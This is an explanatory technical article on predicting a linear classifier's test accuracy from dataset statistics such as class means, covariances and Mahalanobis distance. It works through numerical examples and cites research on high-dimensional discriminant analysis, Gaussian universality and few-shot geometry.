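# Predicting a linear classifier's test accuracy from dataset statistics, without training it

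## What does it mean to predict accuracy without training?

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "dog" or "cat" for a photograph. Its accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly, usually measured by training it on some labelled examples and testing it on others. Accuracy prediction means estimating this share without training the classifier. For linear classifiers, the simplest kind in wide use, a few measurements of the data can predict accuracy fairly well: how far apart the classes are, how widely the examples scatter within each class, and how many classes there are.

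*What can we Learn by Predicting Accuracy?* (Risser-Maroix and Chamand, 2022) lists three uses for predicting accuracy. An engineer choosing among thousands of network designs can drop the weak ones without training them all. A company can estimate how accurate a finished model is on new, unlabelled data. A researcher can compare how hard different datasets are. The paper adds a motive of its own, which is that a formula for accuracy may show what accuracy depends on.

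### Linear classifiers, embeddings and probes

A linear classifier receives each input as a list of numbers, its features. For every class it holds one weight per feature and one offset, and from these it computes a score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A linear classifier assigns each example to the class with the highest score. Training means choosing the weights and offsets so that the classifier puts the labelled examples in the right classes. With two features and two classes, the points where the scores tie form a straight line that separates the two predicted classes. Because this boundary is always straight, the classifier's accuracy depends heavily on how the examples are arranged.

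Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples not used in training. It estimates how accurate the classifier would be on all the data it might be applied to. If that true accuracy is 80% and the test set has 1,000 examples, chance typically moves the measured accuracy by a little over one percentage point, so we shouldn't expect a predictor to match the measured accuracy more closely than that.

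Raw pixels make poor features for a linear classifier, so researchers pass the image through a neural network and use the vector of numbers it outputs, called the embedding. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on embeddings while the network's weights stay fixed. The term comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio fitted probes at different depths of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, to predict the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The error rate on validation images fell from 99% for the probe on the raw input to 31% for the probe after the last block of layers.

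Linear probes are now a routine test of image networks. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) gives a typical recipe: freeze the network, average its final outputs into one embedding vector per image, fit a linear classifier on 50 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and report the accuracy on a separate set of images. Fitting the probe is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio point out, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. The accuracy therefore depends on the embeddings, the labels and a few settings, and very little on chance, which is one reason to think dataset statistics could predict it.

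A high probe accuracy does not prove that the network has learned the classes. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) cautions that a linear classifier will eventually succeed on any sufficiently rich set of features, even a random one. Alain and Bengio saw a similar effect on handwritten digits, where the layers of an untrained network cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. An accuracy predictor has to be right in these cases too, because its task is to predict the probe's accuracy whether or not the network learned the features.

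### Spread within and between classes

Two dataset statistics come up throughout this subject, and a small example is enough to define them. Suppose each embedding is a single number and there are two classes with three examples each. Class A has the values 1, 2 and 3, and class B has 7, 8 and 9. The class means are 2 and 8, and the overall mean is 5.

The within-class variance is the average squared distance of the examples from their own class mean. Here it is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67, in both classes. The between-class variance is the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean. Here it is (9 + 9)/2, or 9. The two variances add up to the total variance, 9.67. A threshold at 5 separates the classes perfectly.

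Stretching each class around its mean gives A the values −2, 2 and 6 and B the values 4, 8 and 12. No single cut separates the classes any more, and the one halfway between the means misclassifies two of the six examples. The between-class variance is still 9, but the within-class variance has risen to 10.67, so their ratio has dropped from 13.5 to 0.84. The statistician Ronald Fisher built a classification method around this ratio in 1936, and many later measures of separability are variants of it.

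Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of features, and the variances are usually added up over all of them. The sum measures the size of the spread but not its direction, and an exact theory needs both. For example, suppose we add a second feature to the first, tight pair of classes, with the values −4, 0 and 4 in both classes. The within-class variance becomes 0.67 + 10.67 = 11.33 and the ratio falls to 0.79, lower than for the stretched classes. Yet a linear classifier that puts no weight on the second feature still makes no mistakes.

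### Four kinds of evidence

"Without training" rarely means that nobody has trained anything. What exists already, and what the prediction saves, depends on the evidence.

Computing statistics of labelled data, like the variances above, requires the embeddings and their labels. Somebody has usually already trained the network that produced the embeddings, so the prediction saves only the training and testing of the linear classifier, or probe, on top. That takes little compute by machine learning standards. Avoiding one probe would hardly justify the effort, so the case for this kind of prediction is stronger when the goal is understanding or when there are very many probes to compare.

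A second source of evidence is the weights of a trained network. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) estimated the accuracy of image networks from their weights alone. This avoids the test run but not the training. They acknowledge that running the network on some held-out data would probably be a very strong competing method, but they mainly hoped to learn what training does to weights.

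The saving is much larger for neural network architectures, which typically take hours to train. An architecture is the plan of a network's layers and connections, before its weights are trained. *How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?* (White, Zela and colleagues, 2021) defines a performance predictor as any function that predicts the final accuracy or the ranking of architectures without fully training them. Some of these methods, called zero-cost proxies, compute a score for the untrained network from one small batch of data.

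Finally, the classifier may already be trained and the test inputs collected, but the inputs have no labels. Predicting accuracy then saves the work of labelling them. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, give the example of licence-plate recognition, where labelling is expensive and even labelling every car would not cover all light and weather conditions. Prediction is difficult here because new data often differ from the training data, which is called distribution shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods in this area commonly assume that the mix of inputs has changed but the relation between inputs and labels has not. This assumption is hard to check without labels.

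### How good is a prediction?

Take four invented classifiers and a predictor that is too pessimistic about all of them.

| Classifier | True accuracy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Pearson r measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. It doesn't depend on the line's position or steepness. For these four pairs, r is 0.998, which is almost perfect.

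The coefficient of determination, r², asks a harder question: does the predictor beat someone who gives the mean accuracy every time?

r² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictor) / (squared errors of the constant guess)

Guessing 0.75 for all four gives squared errors that sum to 0.05. The predictor is wrong by about 0.3 each time, so its squared errors total 0.36, and r² is 1 − 0.36/0.05, or about −6.2. The notation is confusing because the square of Pearson r is 0.996 here. The two are equal for a straight line fitted by least squares and scored on the same data, but not in general.

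Adding 0.30 to every prediction raises r² to 0.996. A high r with a low r² therefore points to an error of scale or offset, which a few known accuracies can correct. Risser-Maroix and Chamand found a milder case when they applied a formula fitted on image data to 28 combinations of text datasets and networks. Pearson r was 0.86, but r² was only 0.46. Refitting the scale and offset on the text data raised r² to 0.74, and the remaining error did not come from scale or offset.

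Rank correlation measures only how well the predictions order the items. Spearman's version is Pearson r computed on the ranks instead of the values. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs the predictor orders correctly minus the number it orders wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs. The table has six pairs, all in the right order, so tau is 1. Swapping the predictions for B and C would put one pair in the wrong order and lower tau to (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Correct order is enough to pick the best architecture from a list, but not to decide whether a model is accurate enough to deploy.

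A method can predict accuracy with small errors and still rank classifiers poorly. In *Meta-Learning for Classifier Selection in Image Datasets*, Nabizadeh Shahre Babak, Koohestani and colleagues (2026) predicted the accuracy of 15 types of classifier on image datasets. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, the average error was about 5 percentage points. But their ranking of the 15 types was only 50% accurate when they used all the dataset statistics, partly because some types perform almost alike.

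Any correlation also depends on how much the cases vary. In *Exploring the Impact of Dataset Statistical Effect Size on Model Performance*, Hatamian, Levine and colleagues (2025) used a census table and a bank-marketing table to test whether the separation between two classes predicts accuracy. They concluded that it is not an effective guide. But one of their main tests compared subsets of 500 rows from the same table, with the same features. Such subsets differ mostly by chance, so there was little real variation in separation to correlate with accuracy. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using separation to make fine distinctions within one dataset than against using it to compare many datasets.

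### Derived formulas and fitted predictors

"Prediction" can mean two different things here. The first is a formula derived from assumptions about the data. Suppose two equally common classes each follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and their means are a distance d apart. The best cut then has accuracy Φ(d/(2σ)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. For the stretched classes above, d = 6 and σ = 3.27, so the accuracy is 82%. Neither deriving the formula nor applying it requires training a classifier.

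The accuracy of such a formula depends on its assumptions. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2026) derives one for many classes, assuming at first that examples scatter around their class mean equally in all directions. With the spread measured in embeddings from DINOv3, a large vision network, this version predicts almost no errors, but a classifier built from the class means was only 85.5% accurate. The mismatch showed which assumption to replace.

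Predicting accuracy without training can also mean using a regression fitted to past cases. The regression is fitted to a meta-dataset, a table in which each row describes a dataset or network and records its measured accuracy. Nabizadeh Shahre Babak and colleagues trained 15 classifiers on each of 56 datasets, 840 in all, to build and check their regression. Unterthiner and colleagues trained about 120,000 small networks. *TAPAS* (Istrate, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) calls its architecture predictor "train-less", but the predictor draws on 800 trained networks for each of 19 datasets, and every new dataset requires a short training run of a small network to gauge its difficulty. *ONNX-Net* (Qin, Auras and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection here, with some 650,000 pairs of architecture and accuracy, most of them from earlier benchmarks.

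White and colleagues distinguish initialisation time, which is spent once, from query time, which is spent on every prediction. A fitted predictor can take under a second per query, but its initialisation may require hundreds of full training runs. This is worthwhile when there are many queries, or when others have already done the training and published the results. The rows used to fit the predictor can also come from a single classifier. Deng and Zheng, for example, trained one digit classifier and measured its accuracy on 3,000 altered copies of a labelled image set.

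Fitted predictors can fail on cases unlike those they were fitted to. Deng and Zheng note that their system would still return an accuracy for a test set with entirely different classes, but that the figure would be clearly incorrect. A predictor can be a compact equation and still be fitted rather than derived. Risser-Maroix and Chamand found their formula by symbolic regression, an automatic search over mathematical expressions, which selected it for how well it matched measured accuracies.

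Interpretability is separate from goodness of fit. To be interpretable, a predictor must at least let a person follow the steps from the inputs to the estimate and tell which input to change to move it. A ratio of two variances meets that standard. The best predictors of Unterthiner and colleagues do not. They reached an r² above 0.98 using 56 statistics of the weights, but the team found no clear and consistent signals when it looked for simple rules behind the predictions. Even a readable equation may not show why it holds. The assumptions behind a derived formula explain this, but a fitted formula needs a separate explanation.

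## When do class means and covariances determine accuracy exactly?

A Gaussian distribution is the bell curve extended to several features, and its mean and covariance describe it completely. The covariance, written Σ, is a table of each feature's variance and how much each pair of features varies together. If every class is Gaussian, the means and covariances are the only properties of the classes that can affect accuracy. For two classes that share a covariance, a one-line formula gives the accuracy of the best linear classifier. If the classifier learns from a limited number of examples, the formula also depends on the number of features and examples. With more classes, or with covariances that differ, a computer generally has to solve a system of equations to find the accuracy.

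### Two classes with known means and covariance

Suppose both classes are Gaussian and equally common, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same covariance Σ. For a linear classifier with weights w, the weighted sums w·x of each class then follow an ordinary bell curve. The two curves are centred at w·μ₁ and w·μ₂ and have the same variance, wᵀΣw. The earlier formula for a single feature therefore gives the accuracy of the best cut:

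Φ( w·(μ₁ − μ₂) / (2√(wᵀΣw)) )

where Φ(z) is again the share of a standard bell curve below z. It remains to choose the weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the fraction is largest when w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), so the best classifier gives less weight to directions in which the classes are widely spread. Substituting these weights gives

accuracy = Φ(Δ/2), with Δ = √((μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂))

Δ is the Mahalanobis distance between the class means. It measures the gap between them in within-class standard deviations and accounts for correlations between features. A distance of 1 gives an accuracy of 69%, 2 gives 84%, and 3 gives 93%.

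Wang and Jiang (2017), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, state the same result as an error rate, Φ(−Δ/2), and note that no classifier can do better. The best possible rule compares how likely each class is to produce x. When the classes share a covariance, the squared terms in this comparison cancel and leave a linear rule, known as Fisher's linear discriminant. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, credit the statisticians Abraham Wald and Theodore Anderson with developing it further.

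Correlations between features can change the accuracy substantially. Suppose two features have variance 1 and the class means differ by 2, but only on the first feature. If the features are uncorrelated, Δ is 2 and the accuracy is 84%. If their correlation within each class is 0.8, Δ rises to 2/√(1 − 0.64) = 3.33 and the accuracy to 95%. The second feature is useless alone, but it varies with the noise in the first, so the classifier can use it to subtract part of that noise. A ratio of summed variances would be the same in both cases.

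The formula requires the true means and covariance. The Gaussian assumption needs to hold only for the weighted sum of the features, and sums of many features are often approximately Gaussian. The formula gives accuracy in terms of Δ, but it doesn't explain why a particular network places two classes that far apart.

### Learning the means from examples

In practice, the means must be estimated from training data. Let n be the number of training examples per class and d the number of features (earlier, d was a distance). To keep the algebra short, suppose the covariance is known and equal to the identity, so every feature has variance 1 and no two features are correlated. Δ is then the Euclidean distance between the true means.

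The estimated mean of each class equals the true mean plus an error, e₁ or e₂. Averaging n examples leaves an error with variance 1/n in every feature. The classifier's weights are the difference between the estimated means:

ŵ = (μ₁ − μ₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

The first part has squared length Δ². The second is noise with variance 2/n in each of d features, so its squared length is close to 2d/n. In high dimensions the two parts are nearly at right angles, so the squared length of ŵ is about Δ² + 2d/n. The length of ŵ is also the standard deviation of the weighted sums within a class.

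Now consider the gap between the true centre of class 1 and the cut, which lies halfway between the estimated means. After multiplying out, this gap is Δ²/2, plus small cross terms, plus half the difference between the squared lengths of e₂ and e₁. Both squared lengths are close to d/n, so they cancel. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives

accuracy ≈ Φ( (Δ²/2) / √(Δ² + 2d/n) )

When Δ = 2 and d = 1,000, with 100 examples per class, 2d/n is 20, the fraction is 2/√24 = 0.41, and the accuracy is about 66%. With 1,000 examples per class, the fraction is 2/√6 = 0.82 and the accuracy is about 79%. As n grows without limit, the accuracy approaches Φ(1), or about 84%. Δ is the same in all three cases, so class separation alone cannot predict a trained classifier's accuracy.

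The number of features d and the number of examples per class n affect accuracy only through their ratio. Suppose the classes differ in only 100 of the 1,000 features. With 100 examples per class, a classifier restricted to those 100 features would reach 79%, and adding the 900 uninformative features would lower it to 66%. The extra features would not lower accuracy if the means were known. As a rule of thumb, estimating the means lowers accuracy only slightly once n is well above 2d/Δ², which is 500 for all 1,000 features. At 500 examples per class, the accuracy is 76%.

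Applying Φ(Δ/2) directly to dataset statistics can also overestimate accuracy, because the squared distance between the estimated means is about Δ² + 2d/n, not Δ². With 100 examples per class, it would be near 24 instead of 4, and the formula would predict an accuracy above 99% for a classifier that achieves 66%. Subtracting 2d/n removes the bias in the squared distance. Any predictor that uses distances between class means has the same problem when there are few examples and many features.

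Ramdas and colleagues give this formula in a slightly different form and note that it becomes exact as n and d grow together in a fixed ratio. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, report that one historian of the field credits the formula to unpublished work by Andrey Kolmogorov in 1967, while another source credits a paper that Šarūnas Raudys published in Russian that year. Raudys and Young (2004), in *Results in statistical discriminant analysis*, reviewed the Soviet literature on small training samples for Western statisticians, to whom most of its results were still unknown.

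Wang and Jiang prove a version for classes with different numbers of training examples. The squared errors of the two means then no longer cancel, and the cut moves towards the class with fewer examples. With Δ = 2, d = 1,000, and 1,500 examples of one class against 500 of the other, their formula gives 85% accuracy on the larger class and 70% on the smaller, a gap that the 77% average doesn't show. Moving the cut back to the right place would raise the average to 78% and make accuracy the same on both classes. With 1,000 examples of each class, the average would be 79%.

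### Learning the covariance as well

A classifier that must also estimate Σ loses more accuracy. Wang and Jiang show that, for equal class sizes, the fraction inside Φ is also multiplied by √(1 − y), where y = d/(2n) is the number of features divided by the total number of training examples. The table continues the example with Δ = 2 and d = 1,000.

| Examples per class | Accuracy, covariance known | Accuracy, covariance estimated |
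|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66% | Not defined |
| 600 | 77% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 84% | 83% |
| No limit | 84% | 84% |

The loss comes from inverting the estimated covariance. With few examples, some directions happen to show very little variance in the training data, and the inverse gives them far too much weight. When y reaches 1, accuracy falls to chance, and above 1 the estimated covariance has no inverse. According to Dobriban and Wager, Alexander Deev derived this classifier's error in 1970, and Raudys did so in 1972.

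The usual remedy is regularisation, which keeps the weights from fitting the training data too closely. Here it means adding a constant λ to every variance in the estimated covariance before inverting it. A very large λ removes the estimated covariance's influence on the classifier. If the true covariance is the identity, that is the best choice, and it brings the accuracy back to the middle column of the table. If features are strongly correlated, it discards the kind of information that raised accuracy from 84% to 95% in the two-feature example.

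Dobriban and Wager derive the limiting accuracy for every regularisation strength λ, assuming that the difference between the class means points in a random direction. Their formula was accurate even in simulations of moderate size, with 500 correlated features and 500 training examples in total. Without regularisation the classifier did poorly, as theory predicts at y = 1, but a small λ worked quite well when neighbouring features were strongly correlated. Older general bounds on classification error, which use the means and covariances in less detail, did not predict that benefit.

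For equally common classes with equal numbers of training examples, the accuracy is Φ(cos θ · Δ/2), where θ is the angle between the learned boundary and the ideal one, measured after rescaling the space so that the covariance is the identity. The dataset determines the best possible accuracy, Φ(Δ/2), and the classifier falls further below it as the angle left by training grows. In the example with a known covariance, θ is about 66 degrees with 100 examples per class and 35 degrees with 1,000.

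These formulas describe the limit where n and d are both large. For finite n and d, *Discriminant analysis in small and large dimensions* (Bodnar, Mazur et al., 2017) derives an efficient way to compute the linear discriminant's error rate when the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance.

When the two covariances differ, the best boundary is curved and Φ(Δ/2) no longer applies, but the means and covariances still determine the accuracy. *A Large Dimensional Study of Regularized Discriminant Analysis Classifiers* (2017) proves that, under mild conditions, the errors of a regularised linear classifier and its curved counterpart converge, as n and d grow, to values that depend on the class means and covariances and not on the random choice of training examples.

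### Any number of classes and other ways of training

With more than two classes, an example's true class must score higher than every other class. Suppose every pair of class means is a distance of 2 apart and the covariance is the identity. Even with known means, the accuracy is 84% for two classes, 48% for ten and 16% for a hundred. Any accuracy formula must therefore include the number of classes as a separate variable. Linear probes also usually learn by minimising a loss, a penalty for wrong or low-confidence predictions on the training examples, instead of computing means and covariances. Logistic regression is the most common example.

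Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models*, derive the limiting test error for this general case. Their inputs are:

- the mean, covariance and frequency of each class;
- the ratio of training examples to features;
- the loss, and the type and strength of regularisation.

The number of classes stays fixed, while the numbers of examples and features must grow in a fixed ratio. If the number of examples grew much faster than the number of features, the classifier would learn its ideal weights, and the theory would no longer account for the effect of limited data.

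A trained classifier's weights minimise the total loss over all the training examples, and no simple formula gives them. In the limit, though, a small set of averages is enough to describe the scores. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (Zhao, Sur and Candès, 2020) shows this for a simpler problem, logistic regression on a single Gaussian cloud of inputs whose labels are partly random. When training has a finite solution, three numbers describe the result: how much the fitted weights exaggerate the true ones, how much random error they contain, and an auxiliary quantity. These numbers are the solution to three equations that depend only on the strength of the signal and the ratio of features to examples.

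Loureiro and colleagues need more unknowns, but these have a similar meaning. For each class, one set gives the average scores of its examples, and another gives the spread and correlations of those scores. A third measures how strongly the scores respond to small changes in the training problem. Each set has a counterpart that describes how the training examples affect the weights.

The equations depend on each other. The averages and spreads determine how strongly the loss pulls on a typical training example. These pulls, together with the class means, the covariances and the regularisation, determine the weights, which in turn determine the averages and spreads. A fixed point is a set of values that stays the same when recomputed from these equations. A computer can look for one by starting from a guess and repeating the calculation until the values settle.

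For a new example from a given class, the scores are Gaussian, with the mean and spread given by the fixed point. The accuracy on that class is the probability that the correct class gets the highest score, and the overall accuracy is the average over classes, weighted by class frequency. With two classes, these probabilities are again areas under a bell curve. Training accuracy needs a separate calculation, and is usually higher, because the classifier was fitted to the training examples.

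The paper's abstract describes a result for "any convex loss", but the theorem is somewhat narrower. The proof requires either that the whole training objective be strictly convex, so that it has a single best solution, or that the loss be strictly convex and combined with a particular penalty on the absolute size of the weights. It also assumes that the fixed-point equations have exactly one solution. The formula still held in the team's experiments that did not meet the convexity requirement, and the team argues, but does not prove, that the fixed-point solution is unique.

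In simulations with 1,000 features and two to five classes, logistic regression's error closely matched the theory. With almost no regularisation, the test error had a sharp kink at the ratio of examples to features above which no linear classifier can fit every training example perfectly. The best amount of regularisation depends on the covariances. For equally common classes with identical spherical covariances, the error kept approaching its optimum as regularisation grew. When one of two classes had ten times the variance of the other, a moderate amount of regularisation was best. Two probes on the same embeddings can therefore differ in accuracy because they were regularised differently, which dataset statistics don't capture.

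This theory is more general than the two-class formula but harder to interpret. The effect of doubling d is clear from the two-class formula, whereas here one has to solve the equations again and compare the results. The theory also needs the full covariance of every class, which is about half a million numbers per class for embeddings with 1,000 features. Loureiro and colleagues point to related results suggesting that the same formulas hold for a much wider family of distributions than Gaussians, and their predictions closely followed the measured error on two image collections.

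### Estimating the best accuracy from too few examples

The formulas so far assume the true means and covariances are known. Estimating these well usually takes at least as many examples as training a good classifier. However, far fewer examples are often enough to estimate how accurate the best linear classifier would be.

In the earlier example, with Δ = 2, 1,000 features and 100 examples per class, the trained classifier is only 66% accurate because it depends on the direction from one mean to the other, which involves 1,000 uncertain numbers. The best possible accuracy depends only on the distance between the means, a single number. The squared distance between the estimated means is about 24, and subtracting the known bias of 20 leaves an estimate of Δ² = 4. The typical error of this estimate is only about 1, because the noise in the 1,000 features largely averages out in their sum.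 That puts the best possible accuracy between about 80% and 87%.

Kong and Valiant (2019), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, turn this idea into a general method, though for a different model of the data. All inputs come from one Gaussian centred at zero. Each label is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β·x)) and −1 otherwise, where β is a hidden weight vector. This is the model behind logistic regression, and it makes the two labels equally common. The best linear classifier predicts +1 when β·x is positive and −1 otherwise, but it still makes mistakes because the labels are partly random. If the inputs have identity covariance, its accuracy depends only on the length of β, and a length of 2 gives about 78%.

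Kong and Valiant estimate the length of β from pairs of examples. For each pair, they take the dot product of the input vectors and flip its sign if the labels differ. The result is zero on average if the labels have nothing to do with the inputs. When they are related, inputs with the same label tend to point the same way, and the average is positive. The square root of the mean over all pairs determines the length of β, which determines the accuracy.

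A single pair provides almost no information, since the noise in its product is typically about √d. Averaging over the roughly n²/2 pairs formed by all n examples reduces the noise to about √(2d)/n. With 10,000 features and 1,000 examples, the noise is about 0.14. For a β of length 2, the quantity being estimated is about 0.37, so it can be distinguished from the noise with a tenth as many examples as features.

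With identity covariance, the number of examples needed for a given precision grows in proportion to √d. Kong and Valiant prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Finding a classifier even modestly better than chance takes a number of examples proportional to d. Ramdas and colleagues describe the same contrast for two Gaussian classes. When the separation is fixed, n needs to grow only slightly faster than √d to detect that the means differ, while prediction problems typically depend on d/n.

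Estimating the accuracy takes more examples when the covariance is unknown. The pairwise products then give too little weight to directions in which the inputs vary little, even if those directions help determine the label. Kong and Valiant correct for this with products over chains of three or more examples, which they combine so that the distortions nearly cancel. If some directions can have almost no variance, estimating the accuracy to within ε takes on the order of d^(1−ε) examples, where d is the number of features. For 10,000 features and an error of 5 percentage points, that is about 6,300 examples before constant factors, which is not much less than d. Fewer examples are enough when all directions have similar variance.

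The assumptions about the labels matter. Kong and Valiant cite earlier proofs that, if labels may depend on inputs in any way, it is NP-hard even to tell whether the best linear classifier has 99% accuracy or none reaches 51%, which means researchers expect no efficient general method to exist. Fewer than 400 images were enough for the estimator to give reasonable results on handwritten digits, even though such images clearly violate the Gaussian assumption. The classification task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 using 784 pixel values.

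The estimate is an upper limit on the accuracy of linear classifiers, and it can be far higher than the accuracy of a probe trained on the available examples. It also does not identify which features are predictive. It is useful mainly for deciding what data to collect. Kong and Valiant give the example of a disease study with genetic and other biological measurements from a few hundred patients. That is too few patients to train a good predictor on about 20,000 genes, but it may be enough to estimate which kind of measurement would support a better predictor.

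## How well do geometric formulas predict accuracy on real embeddings?

Real embeddings are not Gaussian, but the formulas above work well on them when each class is roughly Gaussian in the few directions that separate the classes. When it isn't, they can be badly wrong. Spread in those directions affects accuracy much more than total spread does. A theory from August 2026 uses this to predict how accurately a simple classifier recognises each class in a dataset. Its predictions correlate closely with the measured accuracies, but they are too high unless one parameter per network is fitted to those same accuracies.

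### When real data behave like Gaussian data

Loureiro and colleagues found that their Gaussian formula closely matched real data across whole learning curves, which plot error against the number of training examples. The match held for several two-class tasks and losses, and even after a nonlinear transformation of the features. Earlier researchers had modelled all the inputs with a single Gaussian, which predicted the results of ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) but not those of logistic regression. Loureiro and colleagues instead gave each class its own Gaussian, partly because images produced by generative networks had been found to behave that way.

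Formulas that assume Gaussian features can match the accuracy measured on real embeddings because only the classifier's weighted sums of the features need to be Gaussian, not the features themselves. A non-Gaussian dataset can therefore give nearly the same accuracy as a Gaussian one with the same class means and covariances. Researchers call this Gaussian universality.

*Are Gaussian data all you need?* (Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) examines when even a single Gaussian is enough to predict a linear classifier's error. The inputs form several Gaussian clusters, but a fixed rule called the teacher derives each label from a weighted sum of the features, not from the cluster. If the teacher's weights are uncorrelated with the cluster means, as random weights are, the means have no effect on the error. The proof also requires a symmetric loss, a symmetric labelling rule and a penalty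 on squared weights. If the clusters also share a covariance, a single Gaussian with that covariance gives the same training and test errors. In experiments with random teachers on three image collections, after a random transformation of the features, the training loss followed the Gaussian prediction.

Universality fails in this setting if the clusters' covariances differ strongly, or if the teacher's weights correlate even slightly with the cluster means. In ordinary classification the classes are the clusters, so the best weights depend directly on the means. A linear probe therefore does not meet the conditions for using a single Gaussian, and the theory needs at least one per class.

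Even modeling each class as one Gaussian is not always enough to predict accuracy. Mai and Liao (2025), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, studied two classes whose examples are sums of independent factors, each a random number multiplied by a fixed direction. A few informative factors have a different average in each class, and the rest are noise. They proved that, in high dimensions, accuracy on this data matches accuracy on a Gaussian copy with the same class means and covariances if and only if the random part of every informative factor is Gaussian.

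The many uninformative factors each contribute a little to the score, so their sum follows a bell curve whatever their individual distributions. The informative factors have large weights and are too few to average out, so their distributions affect the shape of the score's distribution. Suppose there is one informative factor, equal to √2 in one class and −√2 in the other, plus noise with variance 1. If the noise is Gaussian, a cut at zero is right 92% of the time. If the noise is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, the means and variances are unchanged, but the same cut is always right because the factor is always positive in one class and negative in the other.

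Mai and Liao tested pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, using 512 training images. For coats and sandals, the informative factors had highly asymmetric distributions, and accuracy on the real images was very different from accuracy on Gaussian copies. For dresses and sneakers, the factors were close to Gaussian, and the two accuracies were much closer.

The training loss also affected what the classifier learned. A least-squares classifier trained on Gaussian copies of the coat and sandal images did practically as well on real test images as one trained on the real images, so least squares had learned nothing from the real images beyond their means and covariances. Logistic regression learned more from the real images and its accuracy was higher, a gain that a formula based only on means and covariances cannot account for.

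The experiment used the images directly, not embeddings, so we can't use it to estimate how often the formulas fail for linear probes. But it suggests that the first thing to check is the shape of the data in the few directions that separate the classes.

### Signal and noise with few examples

A nearest-mean classifier averages the labelled examples of each class and assigns a new input to the class with the closest average. This rule is linear because the input's squared length cancels when comparing squared distances. With two classes, the prediction depends only on the input's position along the line between the two means. The classifier is common in few-shot classification, where each class has only a handful of labelled examples.

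*Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and Haim Sompolinsky, 2022) gives a formula for this classifier's error that combines three properties of the embeddings. To simplify the notation, suppose both classes have the same total within-class variance v, and let L be the distance between their means.

- The signal is s = L²/v, the squared distance between the means relative to the spread within a class.
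- The dimension D is the effective number of directions in which a class varies. If the variance is equal in k directions and zero in all others, D is k. In general, D is the squared sum of the variances along the class's main directions, divided by the sum of their squares.
- The overlap of signal and noise is s·f, where f is the share of the within-class variance that lies along the line between the means.

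With n labelled examples per class, the signal-to-noise ratio is approximately

SNR = (s/2) / √( s·f + s·f/n + 1/(D·n) )

and the accuracy is Φ(SNR). The numerator is half the signal because the boundary lies halfway between the means. The first term under the root comes from the new example's own deviation along the line between the means. The middle term comes from the error in the other class's estimated mean along the same line. The last term comes from chance alignment between the new example's deviation and the error in its own class's estimated mean. Such alignment is weaker when the deviations can point in more directions.

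The formula assumes that the two classes vary mostly in different directions. If they vary in the same directions, the last term doubles, and the result matches the earlier formula for Gaussian classes with a known covariance. If one class is more spread out than the other, its estimated mean is noisier and the classifier is biased toward the tighter class. This bias is proportional to 1/n.

The table below gives the formula's results for s = 0.25, where the distance between the class means is half the typical distance from an example to its class mean.

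| Dimension D | Share of variance along the line, f | Accuracy with 5 examples per class | Accuracy with unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1% | 88% | 99% |
| 100 | 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 100 | 4% | 85% | 89% |

A higher dimension D raises accuracy here, whereas adding uninformative features lowered it in the earlier Gaussian example. Each extra feature in that example brought its own variance, so the total variance grew. Here the total is fixed, and a higher D divides it among more directions. More labelled examples reduce the effect of D, but they cannot reduce the spread along the line between the means, because that spread comes from the new example being classified. With unlimited labelled examples, accuracy depends only on the ratio f/s.

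### Spread along the line between two means

Total within-class variance divided by the squared distance between class means is known as class-distance-normalised variance. The directional version counts only the variance along the line between the means:

directional variance = (variance along the line) / L²

This is the same quantity as f/s. It is the right one because, if the class means are known exactly, only variance along the line between two means affects which side of a nearest-mean classifier's boundary an example falls on. The boundary crosses that line at its midpoint, at a right angle, so an example changes sides only if its deviation along the line, towards the other mean, exceeds L/2. Variance in every other direction only moves examples parallel to the boundary.

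Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, turned this into an upper bound on the error with n examples per class. For C classes the bound is

error ≤ (C − 1) · (14 · directional variance + 28.5 · total normalised variance / n)

where both variances are averages over pairs of classes. The total variance still matters when n is small, because it makes the estimated means inaccurate, but its effect disappears as n grows. The bound assumes nothing about the shape of the classes. Its constants are large, as the team acknowledges. With a tighter version of the constants, it limited the error on two-class tasks to 45% with 500 examples per class and to 25% with a million. Guessing gives an error of 50%.

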